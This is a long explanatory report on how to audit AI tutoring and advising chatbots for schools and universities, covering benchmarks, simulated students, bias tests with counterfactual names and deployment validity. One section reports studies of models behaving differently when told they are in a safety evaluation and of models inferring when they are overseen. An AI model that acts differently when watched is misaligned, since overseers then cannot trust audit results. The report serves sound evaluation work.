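DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest overall score but ranks eighth of the nine models on Basic Education, so a school looking for a tutor should ignore the overall scores. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point, and they found no reliable difference among the top six overall scores.

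The two education models came sixth and seventh on Basic Education and last on Cultivation. Three people co-wrote both ELBench and the paper it cites for those models, so they had no obvious reason to make the models look bad. A school should at least ask what it gets by paying extra for an "education" model.

There is little evidence about tutoring itself. If the 45 Basic Education items divide evenly among the four tasks, only about 11 involve guiding a student. If item scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the unpaired margin of error for a gap between two models would be about 6 points for the module and 12 for the tutoring items. Gemini's 7-point lead over InnoSpark only slightly exceeds the 6-point margin.

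Jiang and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores tended to do worse on Basic Education (a correlation of −0.83), and they suggest that training a model to refuse makes it a less open teacher. But the correlation is based on only nine models, and some of the safety items reward refusing content that is sensitive specifically in China. They also found that on many multiple-choice questions about educational judgement, the models agreed on the same wrong option. They call this a shared blind spot for replies that sound like good teaching but don't fit the stated goal. They may be right, since models from different companies do share mistakes, but the agreement could also mean that some of the answer keys are wrong.

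Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, has a leaderboard for AI tutors called TutorBench. Jennifer Carolan, an investor who co-teaches a start-up class at Stanford, says that one student team got onto it within a few weeks. Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models* quotes her as evidence that AI tutors are improving fast. The team's quick entry might equally suggest that getting onto the leaderboard takes little beyond a good underlying model, in which case a buyer would learn little about the product from it. According to Edtech Insiders, most education technology companies don't test their products on research benchmarks, so few suppliers will have such a result to show.

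In April, Learning Commons, which builds shared tools for AI in education, announced two "evaluators" that rate texts (Learning Commons, 2026). One identifies the background knowledge that a reading passage assumes, and the other rates how much the passage relies on idioms, irony and implied meaning. A school could use them to check whether its pupils are likely to follow an AI tutor's explanations. Because they rate passages rather than conversations, they can't be used to check whether the tutor gave a hint or gave away the answer.

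### When each reply changes the next question

An advising audit can ask every model the same visa questions because each question stands alone. In a tutoring session, only the opening can be the same, because what the student says next depends on the model's reply. One model might ask her what the 3 outside the brackets applies to, and she answers, while another tells her to multiply out the brackets, and she asks how. If each reply can lead to three kinds of response, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible paths after five replies, too many for an auditor to write questions for.

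The auditor can still fix part of the test, and has several ways to do it:

| Design | Identical for every model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a real conversation and score the next reply | Everything said so far | Doesn't test what happens afterwards |
| Script the student's messages | Every student message | The student may ignore what the tutor just asked |
| Freeze a long record of past work | The record and the current question | Doesn't show progress over time |
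| Use a simulated student | The problem, the student's profile and the simulator's settings | Each tutor hears different replies |

TutorMoments combines two of these. The software replays a real transcript up to the moment the teacher chose, then the model being tested takes over as tutor and another language model plays the student (Ai2, 2026). Because every tested model starts from the same conversation, the auditor can compare their first replies as strictly as answers to visa questions.

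*LongTutor* (2026) uses fixed records of real students' work to test whether a model can find facts in the record, diagnose what the student knows and adapt its teaching. The models were good at finding facts but struggled to use them for diagnosis or teaching. In the version that *RegulaTutor* (2026) used, each of the 1,000 cases has 199 past records and a separate current question. Every system gets the same material, so the test is as fair as a single-question test, and it would also expose a tutor that stores a student's history without using it. But each case is a snapshot, so the test can't show whether the student would have made progress after a month with that tutor.

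With a simulated student, the auditor fixes the starting point instead of the messages. *AdaTutor* (2026) pairs maths problems with student profiles that contain particular gaps or misconceptions, and the same problem can appear with more than one profile. It records the simulated student's accuracy before tutoring and at each turn, so the gain is:

gain = accuracy after five turns − accuracy at the start

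A tutor can do well on a measure like this by giving away the answer. The auditor should therefore finish with a new problem that needs the same skill, such as 4(x + 3) = 28 after the equation above, and hide the answer given in the earlier conversation from the simulator.

Paired comparison still works if the auditor treats each starting point as one item, runs it several times for every tutor and averages the runs. The turns within a conversation don't count as separate items, because a tutor that misdiagnoses the error at the start will probably get the later turns wrong too. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, a study of a course tutor, scored 5,563 tutoring turns from only six learner profiles, so more turns from those profiles would have given little evidence about how the tutor handles other kinds of learners.

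### Simulated students

A simulated student is usually a language model instructed to play a learner with certain gaps in knowledge. An auditor can save the profile, prompt, model version and settings, then test four tutors with the same student. A real student would still remember the first session when meeting the second tutor. Simulated students also cost little, and using them avoids exposing real students to a bad tutor.

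Simulated students are often too competent. *BEAGLE* describes a competency bias in which language models tend toward efficient, correct work, whereas novices struggle and go in circles. *AdaTutor* warns that simulated students can drop their assigned misconceptions and fall back on the underlying model's knowledge, in which case a tutor gets credit for correcting a misconception the student never really had.

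Adak and colleagues list this false confusion among five hazards. The simulator may also reveal the correct answer, or its own profile. A real student who multiplies out brackets wrongly doesn't tell the tutor that she has trouble with them, and if the simulated one does, the tutor has nothing left to diagnose. The simulator and the judge may share preferences, and simulated students may not learn the way people do. All five hazards tend to make the tutor look better than it is.

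Simple prompting is a poor way to simulate a realistic student. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, by Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, compared simulators with real maths tutoring dialogues and found that the prompted simulators performed poorly. Training improved the simulators, but they remained limited. Adak and colleagues cite another study in which teachers noticed that simulated students were unrealistically attentive and consistent.

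The course tutor shows how a simulation can become circular. Its developers tested how well it estimated learners' motivation and mental load, but, as *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) acknowledges, the simulated learners' states came from the same family of formulas that the tutor used to infer them. When real students used the tutor in class, the problems included rigidity and "affirmation fatigue", presumably weariness at constant praise, which simulated students would not show unless programmed to.

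EduClaw-Bench, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, follows simulated learners for 30 days. Their behaviour draws on real knowledge-tracing data, which are records of right and wrong answers that researchers use to estimate what a student has mastered. According to Edtech Insiders, almost none of the combinations of model and agent software, including ones with GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen models, tutored well for the whole period. They suggest that tutors need better memory of a student's progress and better planning of practice. The *LongTutor* results make this plausible. But as Adak and colleagues point out, a simulator's biases compound across sessions, so some of the apparent decline could come from the simulated learner.

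Researchers can check a student simulator against real students. *EvalConvoLearn* (2026) compares the spread of behaviours in simulated conversations with the spread in real ones. *TutorGym* (2025) describes a common test for simulated students that learn, which compares their learning curves with those of people. Either check is more convincing than finding that a transcript sounds like a student's.

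A university without such data can check its simulated student with two sham tutors. One replies only "Good, keep going", and the other explains an unrelated topic. If the simulated student improves as much with them as with the candidate products, the improvement doesn't come from teaching, and the auditor should fix the simulator before comparing the products.

The university may not need a simulator for the first round. Its teachers could choose 40 moments from real tutoring sessions, remove the students' names, and collect three replies to each moment from each of three candidate tutors. Marking the 360 replies would take 12 hours at two minutes each. The best two tutors could then have five-turn sessions with a simulated student. A few real students should try the same openings, so that the teachers can check whether the students respond to hints as the simulator does.

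## Testing for unequal treatment of students

A chatbot can do well on average and still serve some students much worse than others. Suppose an advising chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly for nine-tenths of a university's applicants, but only 75% for the other tenth, who mention that they come from a particular country. Its overall accuracy is:

(0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.75) = 0.93

An auditor who reports only the overall score of 93% will miss that the second group gets five times as many wrong answers. Breaking the score down by group won't reveal this either if the test questions never mention who is asking.

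### Changing one fact about the student

To find such differences, the auditor writes counterfactual pairs, two inputs that are identical except for one attribute of the student. The same question about master's courses might come from Emily in one input and Lakisha in the other. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) instead puts a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before a fixed request for advice. The method comes from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts how employers called back more applicants with White-sounding names than with Black-sounding names on otherwise identical résumés.

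Because a chatbot's answers vary between runs, the auditor has to send each version many times and compare the two sets of answers. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) defines equal treatment in terms of probabilities:

p(h | C, a) = p(h | C, a′) for every h

Here C is the content of the message, a and a′ are two values of the attribute, and h is any feature of the answer, such as a recommendation, an assumption or the tone. A chatbot fails this test if it recommends engineering to 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women with the same grades and interests. Each of the 200 answers may still be sensible, so an adviser who read them one at a time could approve them all.

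*Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (Kartholy, Panchal and colleagues, 2025) reports a bias rate of 0% in 75 answers. The team read the answers and used software to search them for stereotyped phrases, such as a mention of race or gender followed by "typically" or "usually". But the chatbot's instructions told it to avoid those words. Only eight of the prompts disclosed the student's identity, and the team did not compare answers to the same question from different students. The test was therefore unlikely to detect unequal treatment, if there was any.

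### The dispute over behaviour plans

In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that reviews technology for children, released an assessment of four AI assistants for teachers. It rated them a moderate risk overall and advised against using them for behaviour plans, which set out how staff should respond to a disruptive pupil.

Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* gives the fullest account of the name test. The researchers gave the behaviour-plan tools from MagicSchool and Google a prompt about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the prompt 50 times with white-coded names (names that Americans associate with white people) and 50 times with Black-coded names, half of them male and half female.

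They found that the plans for Black-coded names were more punitive and those for white-coded names more supportive. Google's tool emphasised "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression for Annie but recommended "immediate" responses for Lakeesha. Kareem's plan mentioned neither positive reinforcement nor how to respond to aggression. *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools* (Coffey, 2025) reports that the answers for Black-coded names were also shorter and less helpful. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who directs the organisation's AI programmes, said that the plans for Black-coded names looked "pretty good" individually and that he noticed the differences only when he compared the whole samples.

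Google switched off the shortcut to its tool while it did more testing. Both companies said they could not reproduce the findings, and MagicSchool added that it tells teachers not to enter students' names.

Both sides could be reporting honestly. Suppose a tool really recommends positive reinforcement in 60% of plans for white-coded names and 40% for Black-coded names. With 50 plans in each group, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about 19 points, so a repeat test of the same size would fail to detect the 20-point difference about half the time. The companies may also have used different prompts or a newer version of the tool. The examples in the press don't settle the matter. Both Annie's and Lakeesha's plans include positive reinforcement, and three plans can't show what the others contained.

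To make such a dispute resolvable, a report has to publish:

- the exact prompt, every name, and the number of runs for each name
- the product, the date, the type of account and, if the company discloses it, the model version
- all the outputs, including any that the researchers discarded
- the rule for calling a plan punitive, written before the test, and how often two graders who couldn't see the names agreed
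- the counts for each group and each tool, with confidence intervals

A company that reports a failed replication should publish the same things. Outsiders could then regrade the original plans with the names removed. That would settle whether the difference existed at the time, which rerunning the prompt cannot do because it only shows whether the difference exists now.

A published rating cannot replace this material. Common Sense Media explains in *How we conduct AI risk assessments* that it repeats prompts, asks companies for information and shows them its findings before publication. It also says that its ratings reflect the judgement of its researchers and advisers, not a formula. Its institute takes money from some of the companies it evaluates but retains editorial control.

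### Comparing free text

Deciding what counts as punitive or supportive is difficult. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 essays by eighth-grade pupils, changing only a sentence about the pupil. They compared each word's odds of appearing in the two sets of comments, adjusting for rare words, and divided the difference by its standard error. They kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a result above 1.96 or below −1.96.

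Comments for pupils described as Black, Hispanic, Asian or female contained more praise and less constructive criticism. The models more often told white pupils to improve their evidence and argument. An auditor who counted only encouraging words would conclude that the models favoured the pupils who were getting less help with their writing.

Stating that a pupil was Black raised the share of the 20 most typical words for that group from about 1.0% to 2.9%. Part of this increase is due to the method, because the researchers measured it on the same comments they had used to choose the words. The word lists stabilised only at around 300 essays per condition, far more than the 50 runs in the behaviour-plan test. When Tan and colleagues used names instead of explicit descriptions, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

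### Which universities and which degrees

In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested university recommendations, which are closer to the work of an advising chatbot. They combined 40 nationalities, three genders and three economic classes into 360 student profiles. They asked three small open models to recommend three universities for each profile and repeated this ten times per model, so the basic prompt alone produced 10,800 answers.

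Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers also scored each university's reputation from 0 to 1 by its place in the QS world ranking, with 0 for any below 1,200th place. The average depended on the economic class in the prompt:

| Model | High class | Moderate class | Low class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
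| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Shailya and colleagues call this "digital gatekeeping", since poorer students can win scholarships to top universities. Suggestions also differed by gender. Women and transgender students received many suggestions in social policy even when the prompt described a strong engineering background. This difference is harder to excuse than the differences by class.

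The study's accessibility score is less useful. It falls as the distance between the student's country and the university's grows, but ten times as fast for low-class students as for high-class ones. A university 5,000 kilometres away scores 0.61 for a high-class student and 0.007 for a low-class one. An auditor comparing groups should score them all with the same formula, even though the difference may reasonably reflect who can afford to travel.

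Leaving out the student's name and gender may not prevent unequal treatment. In Italian, a man who hasn't chosen a degree writes that he is "uno studente" and "indeciso", while a woman is "una studentessa" and "indecisa". In *Beyond Names*, Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026) asked 11 commercial models to suggest five degree courses, wording the prompts in masculine, feminine and neutral forms. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested medicine, communication and biotechnology for the masculine prompt, and nursing, language mediation and psychology for the feminine one. The other two suggestions were the same.

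The researchers scored each list from 0 to 15 for how much science and engineering it contained, giving more weight to courses near the top. They compared the groups using the earth mover's distance, the average amount one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's. Grammar alone produced a distance of 1.20 between men and women, and adding names raised it to 1.73, so grammar accounted for 69% of the difference on this measure. On two other measures, which summarise the mix of subjects, the figures were 61% and 76%. The paper's "up to 76%" is the highest of the three.

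These totals also depend heavily on prompts that begin "You are a student", which ask the model to play the student. The distance was 2.62 with those prompts but only 0.50 when the student wrote in the first person, as real applicants do. The effect on an ordinary chatbot user is therefore probably much smaller than these totals suggest. An auditor working in Italian, French or Spanish should still check every adjective in a test question, because a gendered adjective would give the "neutral" version a gender.

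### Deciding who gets in

In *‘Rich Dad, Poor Lad’*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues audited admissions decisions instead of advice. They generated 30,000 synthetic applicants whose grades, test scores and family circumstances correlate roughly as they do among real American applicants. In about five million prompts, they asked four small open models to act as admissions committees at 60 colleges and admit or reject these applicants.

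The researchers report odds ratios. An applicant with a 20% chance of admission has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. An odds ratio of 2.25 raises these to 0.56, which is a 36% chance. These are the results for three of the models when the prompt gave only a range for the college's acceptance rate:

| Model | Eligible for a fee waiver | First in the family at college | One fifth higher in academic performance |
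|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.25 | 1.89 | 2.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.04 | 5.75 | 2.94 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.86 | 10.30 | 2.45 |

All three models favoured poorer applicants. For Qwen, being the first in the family to go to college helped an applicant more than moving up two quintiles in academic performance (2.45² = 6.0). Asking the models to explain their decisions generally weakened these preferences but reversed many individual decisions. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend auditing a model both with and without explanations.

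Unlike the other studies in this section, this one compares different applicants and adjusts for their academic performance. An auditor who controls the files can more simply change the fee-waiver field and resubmit the same application.

The models in these audits are small or old, but newer ones also treat students differently. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al., 2026) draws on 243,000 multiple-choice answers from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. It compares answers about students given one of 14 descriptions, such as "low-income", with answers about "a student". When the prompt gave no other information, the models' expectations for life after school, on a four-point scale, were 0.59 points lower for low-income students than for "a student" and 0.39 points higher for affluent students.

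Replacing vague descriptions of the student with grades and attendance figures reduced the average gap from 0.19 points to 0.07. *What's in a Name?* (2024) had found that giving a model a number to start from removed most name-based gaps. An advising chatbot should therefore ask for a student's grades before suggesting courses. The audit should still include vague questions, since many students will ask them. DeepSeek Reasoner's gaps remained large even with average grades in the prompt, so this remedy doesn't work for every model. GPT-5.2 had the smallest gaps overall.

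### Baldwin's framework, step by step

Baldwin's *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (2025) sets up a choice in which neither group deserves to win more often. The demonstration works as follows:

1. A teacher asks the model which of two pupils should win a maths award, based only on a test of 20 multiple-choice questions.
2. The pupils' names indicate their race. Baldwin chose five female names for each group from mortgage records, using only names that belonged to one race at least 90% of the time.
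3. Software generates both pupils' answers. They always have the same total (5, 10, 15 or 20 correct), but usually get different questions right, which gives the model some pretext for choosing.
4. Each pair of answer sheets appears in four versions, which swap the sheets between the pupils and reverse the order of the names. With 125 pairs at each of four score levels, this makes 2,000 prompts.
5. Baldwin records each reply as a choice of the Black pupil, a choice of the white pupil, or no choice.
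6. A binomial test then checks whether the choices differ from an even split by more than chance would explain.

The swaps in step 4 ensure that both groups benefit equally from an answer sheet the model happens to favor, or from a tendency to pick the first name. GPT-3.5 chose the Black pupil in 1,061 of 1,596 decisions (66.5%). GPT-4 did so in 291 of 567 (51.3%), which is consistent with no preference.

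GPT-4 declined to choose in 72% of the prompts, including all 500 in which both pupils had perfect scores. Declining was the right answer in those 500, but the refusals overall left fewer decisions to analyse. The 95% interval for GPT-4's preference runs from about 47% to 55%, so a slight bias remains possible. A correct interval would probably be wider, because the test treats all the decisions as independent although they involve only ten names.

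Baldwin also asked GPT-3.5 to explain its choices, and in more than 90% of cases its response retracted the choice. In early trials that stated the pupils' race explicitly, GPT-3.5 made a choice less often, and its responses included comments that race was irrelevant. Asking a model whether it is biased therefore does not test how it behaves.

A university could use the same design for a tool that shortlists scholarship applicants. The design suits an advising chatbot less well, because the chatbot never has to choose between two students, and a forced choice can turn a tiny preference into a lopsided result.

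### What a name stands for

These tests usually use names to signal race or gender, but names also suggest age and social class. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) analysed 300,000 answers from six models and found that gender influenced the choice of name most, followed by age, popularity and race. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), one model judged 93% of the Black-coded names lower in status, while no model judged any White-coded name that way. Baldwin's White-coded names include Mary, Susan and Linda, which were most popular decades ago, so age or familiarity could explain part of any preference.

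Different cues for the same group can give different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue.

The cause of a difference in advice matters less to a university than to a researcher. If Lakeesha gets worse advice than Annie, the university should reject or fix the product, whether the model responded to her race or to her presumed income. But the auditor should report a difference between names, not an effect of race. To attribute the difference to race, the auditor would need names matched for age and popularity, a stated family income, and a second cue to race, such as an explicit description.

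### When students should get different answers

A Canadian student and a Nigerian student need different answers to the same visa question. A pupil who is learning English may need more help with grammar, and Tan and colleagues asked the models in their prompt to address the student's needs. Nghiem and colleagues point out that many American colleges deliberately consider an applicant's circumstances, so a preference for poorer applicants may be partly what a college wants.

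Before seeing any answers, the auditor therefore has to decide for each question whether the attribute should change the answer. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) similarly instructs an automated auditor to remove a user's identity from a message unless it is relevant, as in questions about accessibility or legal rights. Where nationality changes the rule, the auditor needs an answer key for each nationality and should compare error rates instead of wording.

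Money is a harder case because a student who says she is poor should hear about cheaper universities and scholarships, but should still get the ambitious options that a richer student with the same grades would get. The auditor can count the cheaper options and scholarships separately from the ambitious options. The same check works for Tan and colleagues' essays, where extra grammar advice is fine as long as the comments on the argument remain.

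### Equal answers that are equally bad

A product can also pass a test of equal treatment by treating every group equally badly. In the admissions audit, Llama 3.1 rejected nearly all applicants when it had to answer without an explanation, so rich and poor applicants had almost the same chance of admission. In the study of university recommendations, Gemma and Mistral recommended none of the about 46 Indian universities in the ranking, and Llama recommended one. Comparing male and female Indian applicants would not reveal this omission, because the same universities would be missing from both groups' recommendations.

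The auditor should report each group's error rate as well as the gap between groups. If a product gives wrong visa advice to 20% of men and 20% of women, the gap is zero, but the university should still reject it.

A small gap does not automatically make a product worse than the alternative. Evaristo (2026), in *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations*, reports small differences linked to race and gender in maths feedback from nearly 1,000 American teachers. A university could send its own advisers a few of the same pairs, in separate batches so that no adviser sees both versions. If the advisers show a similar gap, the university has reason to fix both gaps, but not to assume that students would be better off without the chatbot.

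### False alarms

Comparing many groups produces false positives, just as comparing many models does. Of Adamczyk and colleagues' 756 comparisons, 111 were still significant after a correction for this. On average, only five or six of those 111 should be false positives, so the pattern is real, but any single result could still be one of them.

A university can avoid most of this problem by testing less. It might choose nationality and gender, write 40 questions whose answers shouldn't depend on either, and run two versions of each question ten times for each trait, which produces 1,600 answers. It should also compare two sets of names from the same group. If Emily and Anne seem to get different treatment as often as Emily and Lakisha do, the test is picking up noise or quirks of particular names. If a gap remains after this check, the university should confirm it on new questions before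 accusing a supplier of bias.

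## What has to be true for a good audit result to justify deployment

Suppose one of the university's candidate chatbots has come through all of these tests. It has the highest score and a clear lead, the advisers agree with the judge's marks, and no gap between groups of students has held up on new questions. The obvious next step is to sign the contract. But the score only describes how the product answered a list of questions in a particular week, and the university wants to know what will happen to next year's applicants. Getting from "this model scored best" to "we may deploy it" takes six premises:

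1. The test questions resemble the ones students will ask.
2. Students will use the same product the auditor tested, and updates won't change it in ways that matter.
3. The model behaves in use as it did under test.
4. Students get the same help from it as the testers did.
5. Good answers lead to good outcomes.
6. The best candidate is good enough.

The argument holds only if all six are true. If a university were 90% sure of each one, and the six were independent, it would be only about 53% sure that all of them are true (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

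### Questions like the students' own

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. Suppose the university calls its result "quality of visa advice", but every test question states the applicant's nationality, degree and type of visa. The score then measures how well the chatbot applies rules when it already has the relevant facts. A real applicant is more likely to write "can I work on this visa?" without saying which visa she has, so the chatbot has to find out.

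Records from three recent trials of AI tutors show how much students' messages vary. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, classifies what undergraduates at the University of Maryland sent to a course tutor. About 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. An audit using only students' mistaken workings would have tested that tutor mostly on messages of a kind its users rarely sent.

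*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied how middle-school pupils in Tennessee used Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Most messages were one- or two-word replies to the tutor's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In Sierra Leone, where teachers wrote the opening prompts and pupils worked in pairs, *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) found about 15 messages per conversation, and only 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers. The questions pupils ask probably depend as much on how a school introduces the tool as on the pupils themselves, so one institution's logs are a limited guide to what pupils at another will ask.

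The best reply to this worry is that an auditor can test each kind of message separately and then weight the results by how common each kind is in practice. Here is an invented example:

| Kind of message | Errors, product A | Errors, product B | Share of the audit | Share of real messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete question | 4% | 6% | 80% | 40% |
| Vague question | 15% | 7% | 10% | 40% |
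| Follow-up question | 10% | 7% | 10% | 20% |

A has a lower error rate than B with the audit's mix, 5.7% compared with 6.2%. With the real mix, A's rate rises to 9.6% and B's only to 6.6%, so a university that chose based on the audit would have bought the product that makes more errors in actual use.

Reweighting works only if the auditor has tested every common kind of message with enough questions, and a kind that makes up 10% of a 300-question set has only 30. The auditor also needs to know how common each kind is in real use. Old emails help, but people probably write longer messages to an office that takes two days to reply than to a chatbot that answers at once. To test vague questions fairly, the tester can keep the missing facts on a card and supply them only when the chatbot asks.

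### The same product before and after launch

Each instructor using Maryland's tutor chose its course materials and whether it explained things directly or guided students towards the answer. Direct explanation was the default, and only two instructors had the guiding mode switched on at the end of the term. Even a flawless audit of the guiding mode could have tested behaviour that most students never saw.

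Audit results also depend on safeguard settings. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) tests how several variants of an OpenAI model respond to requests that could help someone misuse biology. One early variant, with the outer filters off, rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. The tests didn't cover student advising, but a buyer who knows only that a chatbot "runs on Astra" doesn't know enough to predict how it will behave.

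Products also change during studies. Halfway through the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made its tutor open by default instead of waiting for a click. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into a nine-week period. Google and Fab AI defend this as realistic, since any classroom would use the latest version. That's fair, but the trial's result reflects a mixture of two models, and a school will probably get a different model next year.

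Updates can introduce new mistakes even if, as suppliers will say, they make models better, which on average they probably do. Suppose the old version made 10 mistakes on the 300 questions and the new one makes 8, of which 6 are new. An office that had warned its applicants about the old mistakes wouldn't know about those six. The university should at least require the supplier to announce changes to the model, the system prompt and the documents, and to keep the old version running until someone has checked the new one.

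### Behaviour under test and in use

Even an unchanged model might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) looked for this by sending models identical requests with different introductions. The introductions described the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or, in the neutral version, as a standalone request. There were 20 items, each with two wordings and three introductions, and each model answered every prompt seven times, giving 840 answers per model. The language model that judged the answers did not see the introductions.

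OLMo-3-Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was more cautious when it was told of an evaluation:

| Introduction | Refused | Complied with a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 59.3% | 3.6% |
| Live user | 55.0% | 7.1% |
| Neutral | 47.5% | 6.4% |

A safety test of this model would make it look about twice as safe as it is with live users. By contrast, Mistral Small 3.2, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B refused 9 to 20 percentage points less often under the evaluation label than with a supposed live user. An advising chatbot with that pattern would leave more students without an answer than the audit predicted.

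This evidence is thin, and Burnat and Davidson call their study a pilot. The difference in OLMo's refusals between the evaluation and live-user introductions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). A single item produced 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful answers. When a second judge from another company regraded everything, OLMo's caution under evaluation remained, but the contrast between model families mostly disappeared. A change in behaviour also doesn't show that a model is trying to deceive anyone, since it may just be responding to different words.

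A model may also recognise a test that carries no label. Burnat and Davidson cite earlier research showing that models can infer the context of a conversation and behave differently when someone is overseeing them. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model hasn't noticed the test, although a model that has noticed may still answer as it would otherwise.

A university auditing answers to visa questions has less reason to worry that the model will behave differently under test than someone testing for dangerous requests, evasive refusals or sabotage. A model has no obvious reason to give a false fee deadline only to people who aren't auditors. It might more plausibly take more care under test, for example by including a condition that it would omit in ordinary use. The auditor can check for this by asking 40 questions with and without a sentence identifying them as part of an audit, and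 comparing the omissions. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the model may recognise tidy questions as a test even without the label. It is better to avoid the problem by sending real students' messages through the ordinary interface from ordinary accounts.

### What students get out of it

In medicine, *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice* is one of the works that separate a model's performance from the results its users get.

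*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a study in which professional evaluators compared answers to 195 public health questions and preferred the chatbot's. But the questions were already written, and nobody checked what patients did with the advice. It also describes a study in which a diagnostic system called AMIE did well in 159 scenarios, but trained actors played the patients. A frightened person at home may leave out an important symptom that an actor would know from the script.

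Applicants also leave out facts that the chatbot needs. Suppose an audit finds that the chatbot gives the right financial threshold 95% of the time when it knows that an applicant is bringing her husband. In this invented example, 30 of 100 such applicants don't mention him, and the chatbot asks about family in half of those cases. The other 15 get the threshold for a single person, which is wrong for them. About 81 of the remaining 85 get a correct answer (85 × 0.95), and if one in ten of those misreads it, only about 73 of the 100 applicants know how much money they need.

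AI tutors face an earlier obstacle, which is getting students to use them. In Tennessee, 96% of the pupils tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. *Access is Not Enough* reports something similar for younger children.

 

Auditors always use a tutor as a keen, engaged student would, but real students may barely use it. In the two randomised trials in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the children given an AI literacy tutor to use on their own never used it, despite dedicated session time, and the rest averaged 2 to 5 minutes a week. Working with an encouraging human tutor added 1 to 4 minutes a week and raised engagement by 71% to 80%, but use remained low. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for a keen, engaged student, but that most students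 don't use it that way.

Low use should be less of a problem in advising, since an applicant who opens the chatbot already wants an answer. She also knows her own situation better than any tester and can keep asking until the answer fits. These are the best reasons to expect students to do as well as testers, and on simple questions about opening hours or fees they probably will. But applicants often need advice because they don't know which facts matter, and in those cases the reasons are weaker.

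Before any applicant depends on the chatbot, the university can run an inexpensive test of whether people who use it make sound plans. It could give 40 current students a card describing an invented applicant's nationality, savings, degree and family. Half would use the chatbot, half would use the university's website, and all would write down what the applicant should do next. Advisers would then mark these plans rather than the chatbot's answers. Forty students are too few to measure a small difference, but if the chatbot scored 95% in the audit and only 12 of its 20 users write a sound plan, the university has found a serious problem.

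### From good answers to good outcomes

Three randomised trials published in 2026 tested whether AI tutors help students learn. They report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
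| Students | 1,763 in junior secondary school | Low-scoring pupils in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Assigned at random | 48 classrooms | 53 grade-level groups | 30 instructors |
| Length | 8 weeks of lessons | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Use of the AI | Half of mathematics lessons, in pairs, led by a teacher | One click away during daily remedial practice | Optional, through the course website |
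| Comparison group | Usual lessons | Usual remedial teaching, including other software | Same or similar courses without the tutor |
| Effect | +0.26 SD in mathematics | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in mathematics | −0.37 SD in final grades |

The Sierra Leone result is the most encouraging. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the analysis in advance and hired an outside firm, which scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel, so some enrolled pupils are missing from the end of the study.

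Pupils who started stronger gained more. The effect grew by about 0.2 SD for each standard deviation of initial skill, so a pupil one standard deviation below average would gain only about 0.06 SD. Gemini's effect also can't be separated from that of the lessons around it, in which teachers set objectives, paired pupils and led a discussion afterwards. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that the teachers were essential.

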